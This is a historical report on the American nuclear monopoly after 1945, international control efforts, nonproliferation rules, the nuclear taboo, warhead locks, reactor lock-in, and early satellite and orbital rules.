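The United States had far fewer bombs than most people supposed. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives declassified totals of 6 for 1945, 11 for 1946, 32 for 1947, 110 for 1948 and 235 for 1949. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) gives only 13 for 1947 and 50 for 1948, perhaps because it leaves out weapons that lacked some component. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog Restricted Data, the air force asked for at least 123 bombs, and ideally 466, in September 1945, when there was enough material for one or two.

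When Truman learned the state of the stockpile in 1947, he "looked grim and gray", one witness recalled in American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). Planners thought they needed about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union, but the armed forces did not have enough teams to assemble even the few bombs the country had. Hardly anyone outside the top of the government knew this. Senator McMahon complained in 1949 that even senators could not say whether the country had five bombs or five hundred.

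The United States also had limited means of delivering its bombs. Only 23 of the B-29 bombers modified to carry them were in working order at the end of 1946. By late 1948 there were about 60, but at night and from high altitude their crews could not be sure of dropping a bomb within a mile or two of the target, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. The propeller-driven B-29 was also slow, and from 1949 the Soviet MiG-15 could easily catch it.

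In June 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin, and the Western powers supplied the city by air. That July the defence secretary, James Forrestal, asked Truman to transfer custody of the atomic bombs from the Atomic Energy Commission to the armed forces. Truman refused. Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025) describes the meeting, drawing on the diary of the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal. "This is no time to be juggling an atom bomb around," Truman said. He said the bomb was not a military weapon because it killed women and children, an early sign of the later taboo on using it. In September he tacitly approved a policy paper that allowed for atomic war but left the decision to the president. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949, after the airlift had proved able to feed the city.

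Churchill thought that the bomb would restrain the Soviet Union, and some of the evidence supports him. The Red Army was much larger than the Western forces in Europe but did not attack them, and Soviet forces did not shoot down the aircraft supplying Berlin. Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South in the spring of 1950, months after his own first test, and a Soviet record of his talks with Kim Il Sung lists the Soviet bomb among the reasons the Americans might stay out. This is what one would expect if the American monopoly had been holding Stalin back.

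But the same record mentions the Communist victory in China, and the United States had many more bombs in 1950 than in 1948, so provoking it had become more dangerous. During the monopoly, Communists backed by Moscow took over Czechoslovakia, and Stalin tried to force the Western powers out of Berlin. Secretary of State James Byrnes had concluded by the end of 1945 that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations. The CIA judged throughout these years that a Soviet attack on the West was unlikely anyway. The monopoly may have made Stalin more careful about open war, which he had other reasons to avoid after the Soviet Union lost more than twenty million people in the last one, but there is little sign that it made him give anything up.

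Some people wanted to use the monopoly before it ran out. General Arnold, who had brought Whittle's jet engine to America, favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, as did Generals Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay and the mathematician John von Neumann. Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and sometime pacifist, made the argument most clearly. According to someone who heard him speak, he said that the Soviet Union would soon have the bomb, that two nuclear powers would sooner or later fight, and that their war would be far worse than either world war, so America should attack first. The argument depends on the claim that two nuclear powers would eventually fight. The Cold War ended without such a war, but that doesn't show that the risk was small.

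Truman's government never adopted the idea of preventive war. The public was tired of war and wanted the troops home, and many officials thought an unprovoked attack un-American. It would also have been unwise militarily. American planners did not know where the Soviet atomic plants were, and even a limited strike would probably have started a general war in which the Red Army occupied Western Europe for a year or more and millions died. Zaidi and Dafoe add that officials felt little urgency because they were so sure of their lead, which one war plan assumed would last until 1956. Talk of preventive war grew in Congress only in 1950, after the monopoly had ended.

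Sole control of the world's most destructive weapon therefore did not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. It is doubtful that Truman had such an advantage in 1947 or 1948 and chose not to use it, as von Neumann's side could argue, because the United States had a few dozen bombs and poor maps. By the time it had enough bombs and aircraft, the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

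### The Baruch Plan

The American government also tried to trade the monopoly for a system of international control. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, written in March 1946 by consultants under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, proposed such a system. The report argued that inspectors could not police national atomic programmes, so a United Nations authority should own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could help make a bomb. The authority would spread those plants among countries so that no state would gain too much if the system collapsed. The United States would hand over its material and bombs in stages. The plan depended partly on "denaturing" uranium and plutonium so that they would work in power stations but not in weapons, which is not technically possible.

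Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier with friends in Congress, to present the plan, and Baruch rewrote it before announcing it on 14 June. He wanted violators to face swift and certain punishment that no Security Council veto could block. He left most mining to private firms. His plan also began with a survey of Soviet uranium, while allowing the United States to go on making bombs until the last stage.

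Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. All states would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, each would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The American commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, understood the Soviet objection to Baruch's plan. He pointed out that Moscow's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of Soviet research and uranium, and that Baruch wanted the Soviets to disclose both before he decided whether to continue.

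Baruch spent much of his effort trying to stop the great powers from using their veto to block punishment for treaty violations. The veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with or without a vote. In December 1946 the UN's atomic commission backed his plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union would have vetoed it in the Security Council.

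Soviet documents show that Stalin followed the Baruch Plan talks closely. In November he approved a call for international inspection, which his scientific advisers had said was needed to make the Soviet position look less weak. David Holloway argues in his Wilson Center commentary, *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, that this does not mean Stalin wanted an agreement, since he was already building a bomb and wished to deny the Americans any political gain from theirs. According to the US Energy Department's history, published by OSTI, a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his bomb and knew that Truman would not give up his.

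Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that so many things worked against international control that a better-run negotiation would still have failed. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown the United States which Soviet sites to bomb. If the United States had given up its bombs early, Western Europe would have faced the Red Army without their protection. Zaidi and Dafoe think a bargain would have required something like Stalin's death in 1945, or the United States and the Soviet Union being roughly equal in strength.

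The best chance to make a different offer came earlier, in 1944, when the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about the bomb before using it and to start talks on controlling it. Ord thinks little would have been lost, since Soviet spies already knew of the project, but he is unsure that it would have prevented an arms race. The offer would at least have reached Stalin before he began his crash programme. After August 1945, a fairer plan could probably have done no more than show more clearly who was refusing. American officials also had little reason to offer more while they wrongly believed that their monopoly would last a decade or longer, which made an already difficult agreement slightly harder to reach.

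### Followers and the hydrogen bomb

Five countries had tested an atomic bomb by the end of 1964, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognized those five as nuclear-weapon states.

| Country | First fission test | Lag behind the United States |
|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | – |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 4 years 1 month |
| Britain | October 1952 | 7 years 3 months |
| France | February 1960 | 14 years 7 months |
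| China | October 1964 | 19 years 3 months |

The longer lags are weak evidence of how well the Americans kept their secrets. China decided to build a bomb only in 1955 and tested one less than ten years later, and France also started late. The Soviet Union took four years from the start of its crash programme and Britain nearly six from its decision, compared with about three years of full effort for the United States. The later countries knew that a bomb would work but still did not build one faster than the United States had, because they had to produce the same uranium or plutonium, usually with less money.

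A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to set off fusion, the joining of light nuclei, and can be hundreds of times more powerful. The dates below are Ord's, except that the Soviet Union has two because its 1953 test used fusion but got most of its energy from fission. It tested a true hydrogen bomb in 1955.

| Country | First hydrogen bomb test | Years behind the United States | Years since its first fission test |
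|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1952 | – | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1953 or 1955 | 1 or 3 | 4 or 6 |
| Britain | 1957 | 5 | 5 |
| China | 1967 | 15 | 3 |
| France | 1968 | 16 | 8 |

The Soviet Union, Britain and China all moved from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb faster than the United States had. They knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible, and the United States had also been slow to start. American physicists had discussed the weapon during the war, but Truman ordered an all-out effort only in January 1950, in response to the Soviet atomic test. The first American hydrogen explosion came less than three years after that order, about as long as China took between its first atomic and hydrogen tests.

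Fissile material probably helps to explain why France was slower than China to move from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb. China's first bomb used uranium-235, so China already had a plant to separate that isotope. France had started with plutonium. Its bomb designers wanted highly enriched uranium for a hydrogen bomb, but the French separation plant was not producing it until 1967.

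## How far the United States set the rules for nuclear technology

After 1949 the United States could no longer decide alone who would have nuclear technology. It could still offer reactors, fuel and protection to countries that accepted its terms, and it began doing so within a few years. It is hard to say how much of its influence over the rules that followed came from having been first, because it was also the richest country in the world and had the most allies.

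### Who may have the bomb

On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed at the United Nations that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and plutonium to an international agency for use in power stations, medicine and farming. The speech, known as Atoms for Peace, reversed the policy of secrecy in the 1946 Atomic Energy Act. Secrecy had not stopped the Soviet Union or Britain from building nuclear weapons, and both could soon offer reactors to other countries. The United States had more to gain from supplying the technology and setting the conditions than from secrecy. In 1954 Congress changed the law so that American firms could build reactors and sell them abroad.

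The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957, with an American congressman, Sterling Cole, as its first director. The nuclear powers gave it little nuclear material. Its main job became safeguards, which means checking a country's records of nuclear material and sending inspectors to see that none has gone into weapons. Oppenheimer's group had argued in 1946 that inspectors could not police national programmes, but inspection was the most that other governments would accept.

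The United States also attached conditions to its sales. Under US law, as New Paradigms Forum's *A New Approach to Civil Nuclear Cooperation Policy* sets out, a buyer must accept IAEA safeguards, guard the material, and get American consent before it enriches, reprocesses or passes on what it bought. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 and reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel, so either can produce material for a bomb. The early agreements were looser. India had a research reactor from Canada and heavy water for it from the United States, and had promised to use them peacefully. On 18 May 1974 it exploded a device containing plutonium from that reactor, which it described as a peaceful test.

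The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann has found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes later. But Nicholas Miller, also a political scientist, argues that countries with nuclear power programmes have seldom gone on to build a bomb, partly because they attract more scrutiny and have more to lose from sanctions. Both may be right, since civilian help gives a country some of the means to make a bomb and also gives the supplier leverage over that country.

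The idea of a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came from Ireland, which had no bombs or reactors and began pressing for such a treaty at the United Nations in 1958. American and Soviet diplomats later wrote the text together. The Soviet Union mainly wanted to keep West Germany from getting the bomb, and agreement became possible once the United States dropped a plan for a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and crews of mixed nationality. In August 1967 the two governments submitted identical drafts.

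The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Members without the bomb promise never to acquire one and accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. The five recognized nuclear states promise not to help anyone else get the bomb and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Countries without the bomb had insisted on the disarmament promise, a right to civilian technology, and a review of the treaty after 25 years. Two of the five nuclear states, France and China, joined only in 1992. In 1995 the members made the treaty permanent.

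India's test exposed a gap in the rules for exporters. In 1975 seven suppliers, including the Soviet Union and France, which had not yet joined the NPT, began meeting in London to agree on what they would sell and on what conditions. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose guidelines each member enforces through its own law. In 2008 the group exempted India from its main condition at Washington's urging, although India had never joined the NPT and its test had prompted the group's creation.

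In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear states. There were four at the time, and there are now nine: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes, plus India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their soil.

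Comparing the 25 nuclear-armed states once forecast with the nine that exist today overstates the effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the forecasts leaned heavily on which countries could build a bomb, and many of those never decided to. Governments that changed course are better evidence. Sweden worked on a bomb but dropped the idea in the 1960s, largely for its own reasons. The Soviet Union generally took back the used fuel from reactors it had built for its allies, so that they could not extract the plutonium. South Korea gave up buying a French reprocessing plant in 1976, and Taiwan closed a secret nuclear weapons programme in 1988, both under American pressure. Each relied on the United States for its defence and much of its nuclear supply. The threat of losing that ally persuaded them, and it would have been just as strong if another country had tested the first bomb.

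### The taboo on use

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald credits a norm that led both leaders and the public to see using one as illegitimate. She traces the norm to horror at Hiroshima, and then to protest movements, governments without the bomb, and Soviet peace campaigns. The protests grew after March 1954, when fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

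For several years the American government was the most important opponent of the norm against using nuclear weapons. Truman regarded their use as virtually taboo, although he sent bomb components to Guam during the Korean War as a signal to China and the Soviet Union, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*. Eisenhower's administration rejected the idea that any weapon was off limits, and treated nuclear options as an ordinary part of crisis diplomacy and war planning. In 1955 Eisenhower told reporters that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons "just exactly as you would use a bullet". Yet he did not use them in Korea, Indochina or the crises over the islands off Taiwan.

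Many people explain this record by deterrence, the fear of retaliation. What The American Prospect (1994) calls orthodox history holds that a succession of American doctrines deterred Soviet aggression and so prevented nuclear use. Deterrence explains well how the two superpowers treated each other, but it explains less well why nuclear powers did not use the bomb against opponents without it. Examples include the American war in Vietnam, the Soviet war in Afghanistan and Britain's war over the Falklands.

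Sceptics of the taboo answer that North Vietnam had nuclear-armed allies, and that nuclear weapons would have done little good against guerrillas. The second argument is stronger. Before the 1991 war with Iraq, General Colin Powell had a few officers work out how many small nuclear weapons it would take to wreck an Iraqi tank division in the desert. He wrote in his memoirs that it would have taken a great many, and he had the study destroyed. His decision to destroy it fits Tannenwald's account, but the number of weapons needed would have been enough on its own to rule them out.

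Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tried to separate the two motives in a 2013 survey experiment. They asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a terrorist laboratory, and varied how likely each was to succeed. Support for the nuclear strike rose steeply as its advantage grew, and they concluded that the public's aversion to nuclear use was weak. But survey respondents don't have to give the order, and Tannenwald's evidence is mostly about officials who did face the choice. Deterrence was probably the main reason nuclear states didn't use the weapons against each other. In the other wars, nuclear use was already unattractive, and the norm made it harder even to discuss.

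The United States contributed to the norm against using nuclear weapons by holding back when it could have used them at little risk, above all in the early 1950s. But it did not control the norm. Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, tried and failed to break down the distinction between nuclear and other weapons.

### Locks on warheads

Permissive action links are locks that keep a nuclear weapon from working unless someone enters a code held by higher authority. They began as a way to control allies' access to American weapons. By 1960 the United States had stationed thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe, some of them on allied aircraft under a light American guard. Officials wanted the locks to prevent an ally from seizing a weapon, or "a psychotic attempt to fire one", according to a document published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington.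 President Kennedy halted further shipments to Europe until there were plans to install the locks. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), which Kennedy issued on 6 June, committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO, whether American or allied troops held it.

The United States wanted the Soviet Union to have locks on its nuclear weapons too, because an unauthorized Soviet launch would have killed Americans. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the idea in a public speech. The disclosure carried little risk, since knowing that a lock is useful does not show anyone how to design a warhead.

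Jeffrey Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, uses differences in complexity to explain why the United States has shared some nuclear safety technology with rivals and withheld the rest. A speech can convey a simple idea, but engineers must fit a modern lock into the warhead, so each side would have to trust the other with sensitive details of its weapons. After 2001 the United States gave Pakistan money and equipment to guard its arsenal but not American locks. Lawyers worried that supplying them would breach the NPT, and Pakistani officers feared that American devices might contain a hidden way to disable their bombs.

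Adoption was uneven. The Soviet Union and France fitted locks, and Pakistan says that it has developed its own. Britain's submarine crews can launch without a code from the government, and until 1998 a simple key armed the Royal Air Force's nuclear bombs. The American navy held out for some thirty years, keeping such locks off its submarine missiles throughout the Cold War because it feared that a surprise attack would cut the submarines off from whoever held the codes. Little is publicly known about the use of locks in Israel, India and North Korea. The United States invented the practice and gave the idea away, but it could not make others follow it.

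Cooperation with China on nuclear safety went well while relations were good. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, the former Los Alamos director Siegfried Hecker (2026) recalls that China was a latecomer and eager to learn. In 2016 the two countries opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. Strategic competition has since derailed the official work, according to NTI (2026), a Washington non-profit group. In July 2026 NTI helped to bring experts from both sides to the centre to keep some conversation going.

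Safety practice in power stations tended to spread after disasters, as aircraft safety practice had after the Comet crashes. American operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Operators worldwide formed a similar association in 1989, three years after Chernobyl.

### The reactor that won

More than four in five of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which need enriched uranium and use ordinary water to slow neutrons and carry away heat. In the 1950s Britain and France favoured reactors that ran on natural uranium, with graphite to slow neutrons and gas to carry away heat, and Canada developed one that used heavy water.

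The American navy chose light-water reactors because they were compact enough to fit in a submarine. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the programme, and the first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, put to sea in January 1955. When the government wanted a civilian power station quickly, Rickover's team adapted a reactor meant for an aircraft carrier. The plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, was running less than four years after work began, according to Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?*.

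The economist Robin Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, uses this history to illustrate technological lock-in. Lock-in can occur when a technology has dynamic increasing returns, meaning it becomes cheaper and more reliable as more people build and use it. Suppose gas-cooled reactors would be the better buy once fifty existed, but only three are running, compared with twenty light-water reactors. A utility comparing today's prices picks light water, and its order makes light water cheaper still for the next utility. Nobody has a reason to pay for the forty-seven additional gas-cooled reactors needed to find out that they would be better. The market can therefore settle on the worse design. Cowan argues that it did, because the navy's early work gave light water a head start that rival designs could not overcome once they were ready to compete.

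Government money lengthened the American head start. The Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) estimates that the Atomic Energy Commission accounted for about a fifth of federal research spending just after the war, and that around 40 per cent of its research budget went to power reactors. From 1957 the Price-Anderson Act also limited what operators would owe after an accident. The study estimates, with high uncertainty, that by 2005 this protection may have been worth at least as much as the commission's entire spending on civilian reactor research between 1954 and 1972. In the mid-1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold about a dozen plants at fixed prices. These sales persuaded many utilities that nuclear power was cheap, though both companies lost heavily on them.

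Abroad, fuel mattered as much as price. Britain sold one gas-cooled reactor each to Japan and Italy, and because these ran on natural uranium, the buyers did not need American fuel. Light-water reactors needed enriched uranium, and the United States then produced nearly all the enriched uranium on sale outside the communist world. *Government Support*, from the blog Atomic Insights, describes exporting light-water reactors as Washington's last means of controlling the spread of nuclear technology. The United States offered Western Europe long-term fuel supplies and loans. France gave up its own gas-cooled design in 1969 and built its fleet under licence from Westinghouse.

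The Soviet Union was the first country to send nuclear electricity to a public grid, in 1954. Britain opened a much larger station at Calder Hall in 1956, a year before the United States opened Shippingport, but British gas-cooled reactors did not become the world standard. The American lead in naval reactors mattered more, because a rich government kept buying them.

Cowan's claim that light water was inferior is harder to test, since no other design received comparable money. Britain's second generation of gas-cooled reactors ran badly late and over budget, which is some evidence against it. Soviet engineers also chose pressurized light water for their submarines and later exported it, so the design had merits that don't depend on American salesmanship. However, lock-in did constrain the United States, the first developer. Oak Ridge ran an experimental reactor fuelled with molten salt from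 1965 to 1969, and Washington then ended the programme. China, drawing on Oak Ridge's published work, started its own molten-salt reactor in 2023.

American reactor designs are still in use, although the United States no longer controls the nuclear business. China operates Westinghouse's AP1000 reactors and is building its own version, the CAP1000, according to Yanliang Pan's article for the American diplomats' association. Russia is the leading reactor exporter. A 2017 Carnegie Endowment commentary predicted that China and Russia would gain influence over nuclear rules as their market share grew, and questioned whether either gave enough weight to safety and security in its dealings with customers.

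### Which rules held

American power was at its greatest, relative to everyone else's, when Baruch's plan failed. The NPT came two decades later, when Soviet missiles could reach American cities. That timing fits the argument by Boudreaux and colleagues, reviewed in Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), that the treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from limiting the number of nuclear states. The United States still had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, so the treaty probably depended on both being vulnerable rather than on their having equal arsenals. On this view, the United States had to lose its nuclear monopoly before it could establish its most successful rule.

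The physical nature of nuclear technology also helped the United States set the rules. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that others can observe nuclear infrastructure and that the technology has a narrow range of uses. An enrichment plant or a reactor is hard to hide for long, and few factories need one for anything else.

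| Rule | Who had to agree | How it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No use in war | Each nuclear state, for itself | Unbroken since 1945 |
| No new nuclear states | The superpowers and nearly everyone else | Four more since 1968, one of which had joined the treaty |
| Conditions on nuclear exports | The main suppliers | In force, with an exemption for India |
| Locks on warheads | Each nuclear state, for itself | Partial |
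| Limits on American and Russian arsenals | Washington and Moscow | None since February 2026 |

The limits on arsenals have fared worst. From 1972 the two superpowers signed a series of agreements that capped and later cut their long-range weapons. The last, New START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It ended on 5 February 2026, leaving no such limit for the first time in decades. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Jeffrey Lewis and Aaron Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman was still complaining that talks should have begun already (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia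 Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

The NPT's review conference failed in May 2026, after four weeks of talks in New York. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, withheld the final draft because he saw there was no consensus. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which were under IAEA safeguards. It was the third conference in a row to end without an agreed document. The United States had blocked agreement in 2015, over a proposed meeting on banning weapons of mass destruction from the Middle East, and Russia had done so in 2022, over a Ukrainian power station that its troops had occupied.

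Viet called the third failure disastrous. Mark Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that all three conferences broke down over a single regional issue and concludes that they should not focus on such issues. His diagnosis is more hopeful, because the members still back the treaty's main promises. But an attack on safeguarded sites gives other governments a reason to doubt that accepting inspectors will protect them, and changing the agenda will not remove that doubt.

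In November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) traces the vow to Reagan and Gorbachev in 1985. The three leaders also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). They announced no talks on reducing arsenals. Trump has wanted a three-way treaty since his first term, but China has always refused because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs.

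## Satellites and rockets since 1957

A satellite stays up because it moves sideways so fast, at about 28,000 kilometres an hour in a low orbit, that the Earth curves away beneath it as quickly as it falls. Reaching that speed takes a large rocket, and in the 1950s the only governments building rockets that large wanted them to carry nuclear warheads between continents. On 4 October 1957 a Soviet R-7 missile put the first satellite, Sputnik 1, into orbit, ahead of the United States, which had been first with the atomic and hydrogen bombs.

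### Lags of four months and forty years

| Country | First satellite on its own rocket | Lag behind the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | October 1957 | – |
| United States | January 1958 | 4 months |
| France | November 1965 | 8 years 1 month |
| Japan | February 1970 | 12 years 4 months |
| China | April 1970 | 12 years 6 months |
| Britain | October 1971 | 14 years |
| India | July 1980 | 22 years 9 months |
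| Israel | September 1988 | 30 years 11 months |

The American lag was short because American engineers did not need to copy anything. Both governments had announced plans to launch satellites in the summer of 1955. In September 1956 the US Army's rocket team under Wernher von Braun, who had designed Germany's V-2 missile, flew a rocket that could probably have put a small satellite into orbit if its last stage had carried fuel. But the government had chosen Vanguard, a new rocket with fewer military connections, to launch the satellite. Vanguard blew up on its pad in December 1957, and von Braun's team launched Explorer 1 eight weeks later.

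The Soviet Union lost its lead in the number of launches within a year of launching Sputnik. In 1958 the United States succeeded in five of 23 attempts, and the Soviet Union in one of five. By 1961 the United States had 23 successes a year and the Soviet Union five. Soviet rockets could still lift much heavier loads, because the R-7's designers had planned for a very heavy warhead, and this helped Yuri Gagarin to orbit the Earth on 12 April 1961. The United States put John Glenn into orbit ten months later, and is the only country to have landed people on the Moon.

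China sent up its first astronaut in October 2003, 42 years and six months after Gagarin. It had started a crewed programme around 1970 but soon dropped it for lack of money, so for most of that time it was not trying. The satellite lags in the table, like the lags between atomic tests, also include years when countries were not trying. Over eighty countries have operated satellites, but only fourteen have been able to launch one themselves, because most were content to buy launches from others. Britain had a satellite in orbit by 1962, launched on an American rocket. It cancelled its own rocket, Black Arrow, in July 1971, then used the one it had already built to launch a satellite that October.

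Relying on another country's rocket could mean accepting that country's conditions. When France and West Germany built a communications satellite called Symphonie, the United States agreed to launch it only as an experiment that would not compete commercially with Intelsat, the international satellite operator that American interests then dominated. Symphonie was launched on those terms in 1974. Europe's own rocket, Ariane, first flew in 1979, and by the mid-1980s it was taking commercial business from American launchers. The condition on Symphonie was the best argument Ariane's supporters had, though the rocket also had other causes, including French ambition.

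### Sputnik and the right to pass overhead

An aircraft needs permission to cross a border because states treat the air above them as their own, but in the 1950s no rule settled how high that ownership reached. President Eisenhower wanted satellites to pass freely over the Soviet Union and photograph its closed territory. Colonel Delbert Terrill's history of early space law traces his concern to Pearl Harbor, which left Eisenhower determined never to expose the United States to another surprise attack. In July 1955 Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, under which each side would let the other photograph it from aircraft, but the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev rejected the plan as spying.

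James Lay's *U.S. Scientific Satellite Program* (1955), a policy paper for the National Security Council, presented a small research satellite as a way to test the principle of "freedom of space". The satellite would be part of the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide scientific programme. Albert Lai explains that officials hoped nobody would object to such a harmless satellite, and that this would set a precedent for reconnaissance satellites. The US government was trying to create customary international law, which develops without a treaty, from what states do and accept over time.

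Sputnik set the precedent for satellites flying over other countries. It crossed borders all over the world, and no government protested, according to NASA's *Dwight D Eisenhower and a Nose Cone*. Four days after the launch, Donald Quarles, a senior Pentagon official, summed up a conversation with Eisenhower by remarking that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally". The United States lost first place partly because it had chosen a civilian rocket, though historians still argue over how much the overflight plan influenced that choice.

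Sputnik settled whether satellites could pass over other countries, but not whether they could spy on them, because it carried no camera. In May 1960 Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security* recounts that Charles de Gaulle, the French president, then asked Khrushchev about the cameras in a Soviet satellite that was passing over France. Khrushchev answered that he was complaining about aircraft, and that anyone was welcome to photograph his country from a satellite.

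He may have thought the offer gave little away. That August an American Corona satellite returned its first film, which covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined, and the Soviet government changed its position. In June 1962 Soviet diplomats at the United Nations proposed a ban on gathering intelligence from orbit. They argued that the practice was espionage and therefore illegal interference in a state's affairs, while the Americans held that any observation for a nonaggressive purpose was lawful. Quarles had said that the United States would not object to Soviet surveillance satellites, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Surveillance from Space*.

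The Soviet Union got its own usable film from orbit in 1962. In the autumn of 1963 its diplomats dropped their demand for a ban on reconnaissance satellites, and agreement followed quickly. The Outer Space Treaty, which opened for signature in January 1967, made space free for all states to explore and use, barred any state from claiming sovereignty there, and prohibited nuclear weapons in orbit. It did not mention reconnaissance, which both sides took as permission. In 1972 they promised not to interfere with the satellites each used to check the other's missiles.

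The Soviet Union thus shaped the rule of free passage by launching Sputnik, but the rule helped the United States more. The Soviet Union was secretive, whereas its officials could learn a lot about American industry and bases from maps and newspapers. Free passage would probably have become the rule anyway. The American Academy points out that nobody could hold space by force the way an army holds land, so both sides needed some accommodation. Sputnik removed the chance of a dispute over the first flight, because the Soviet government could hardly claim that others needed permission after sending a satellite over nearly every country without asking.

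### First come, first served

No state may own part of space, but a satellite operator can acquire something close to a property right through its use of radio. Two satellites that broadcast to the same area on the same frequency interfere with each other. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio, gives priority mainly by filing date. A government files the orbit and frequencies of a planned satellite on the operator's behalf, and anyone who later files for a conflicting use must negotiate with the earlier filer and avoid causing harmful interference. Once the satellite is working, the ITU enters it in a master register, and the operator keeps that protection for as long as the network stays in use. The right can last for decades because the operator can replace old satellites with new ones.

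This matters most in the geostationary orbit, a ring about 36,000 kilometres above the equator where a satellite circles the Earth once a day and so appears still from the ground. Satellites that share frequencies and serve the same region usually need to be a couple of degrees apart, which leaves fewer than two hundred places in the ring. The United States put the first satellite there in 1964, and by the 1970s rich countries were taking the best positions over their own markets.

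Countries that had not yet launched anything objected to giving priority to the earliest filings. In 1976 a group of equatorial states met in Bogotá and claimed the parts of the geostationary orbit directly above them, but no other country accepted the claim. They and other developing countries gained more through the ITU, which by 1988 had reserved at least one position for every member, with frequencies in certain bands, whether or not that country had a satellite. Most commercial traffic uses other bands, where earlier filings still get priority.

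Priority goes to the first country to file, even if another country builds first. Around 1990 Tonga, which had no satellites, claimed sixteen geostationary positions, gave up many of them after protests, and rented out others. To discourage such "paper satellites", the ITU cancels a claim if no satellite has used it within seven years. Since 2019 it has also set milestones for large constellations in low orbit. The operator must have a tenth of its satellites in orbit within two years of the seven-year deadline, half within five years of it and all within seven, or the ITU reduces the claim to roughly the number launched. In December 2025 Chinese organisations filed for around 200,000 satellites. To keep the whole claim, they would need some 20,000 in orbit by about the end of 2034.

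The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) cannot penalize anyone and relies on governments to enforce its rules at home. It also does not allocate altitudes in low orbit. An operator that fills an altitude with satellites therefore gains an unregistered practical hold on it, because later operators have to steer around those satellites.

### GPS

Satellite navigation began with Sputnik's radio signal. Physicists at Johns Hopkins University noticed that its frequency shifted as the satellite approached and receded, and worked out the orbit from the shift. They then saw that someone who knew the orbit could use the same method to find their own position. The American navy had a system based on this by 1964.

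The Pentagon began the Global Positioning System (GPS) in 1973. Each GPS satellite broadcasts its position and the time, and a receiver uses the signal's travel time to calculate its distance from the satellite. The receiver needs four satellites because it has to solve for four unknowns, its three position coordinates and the error in its own clock.

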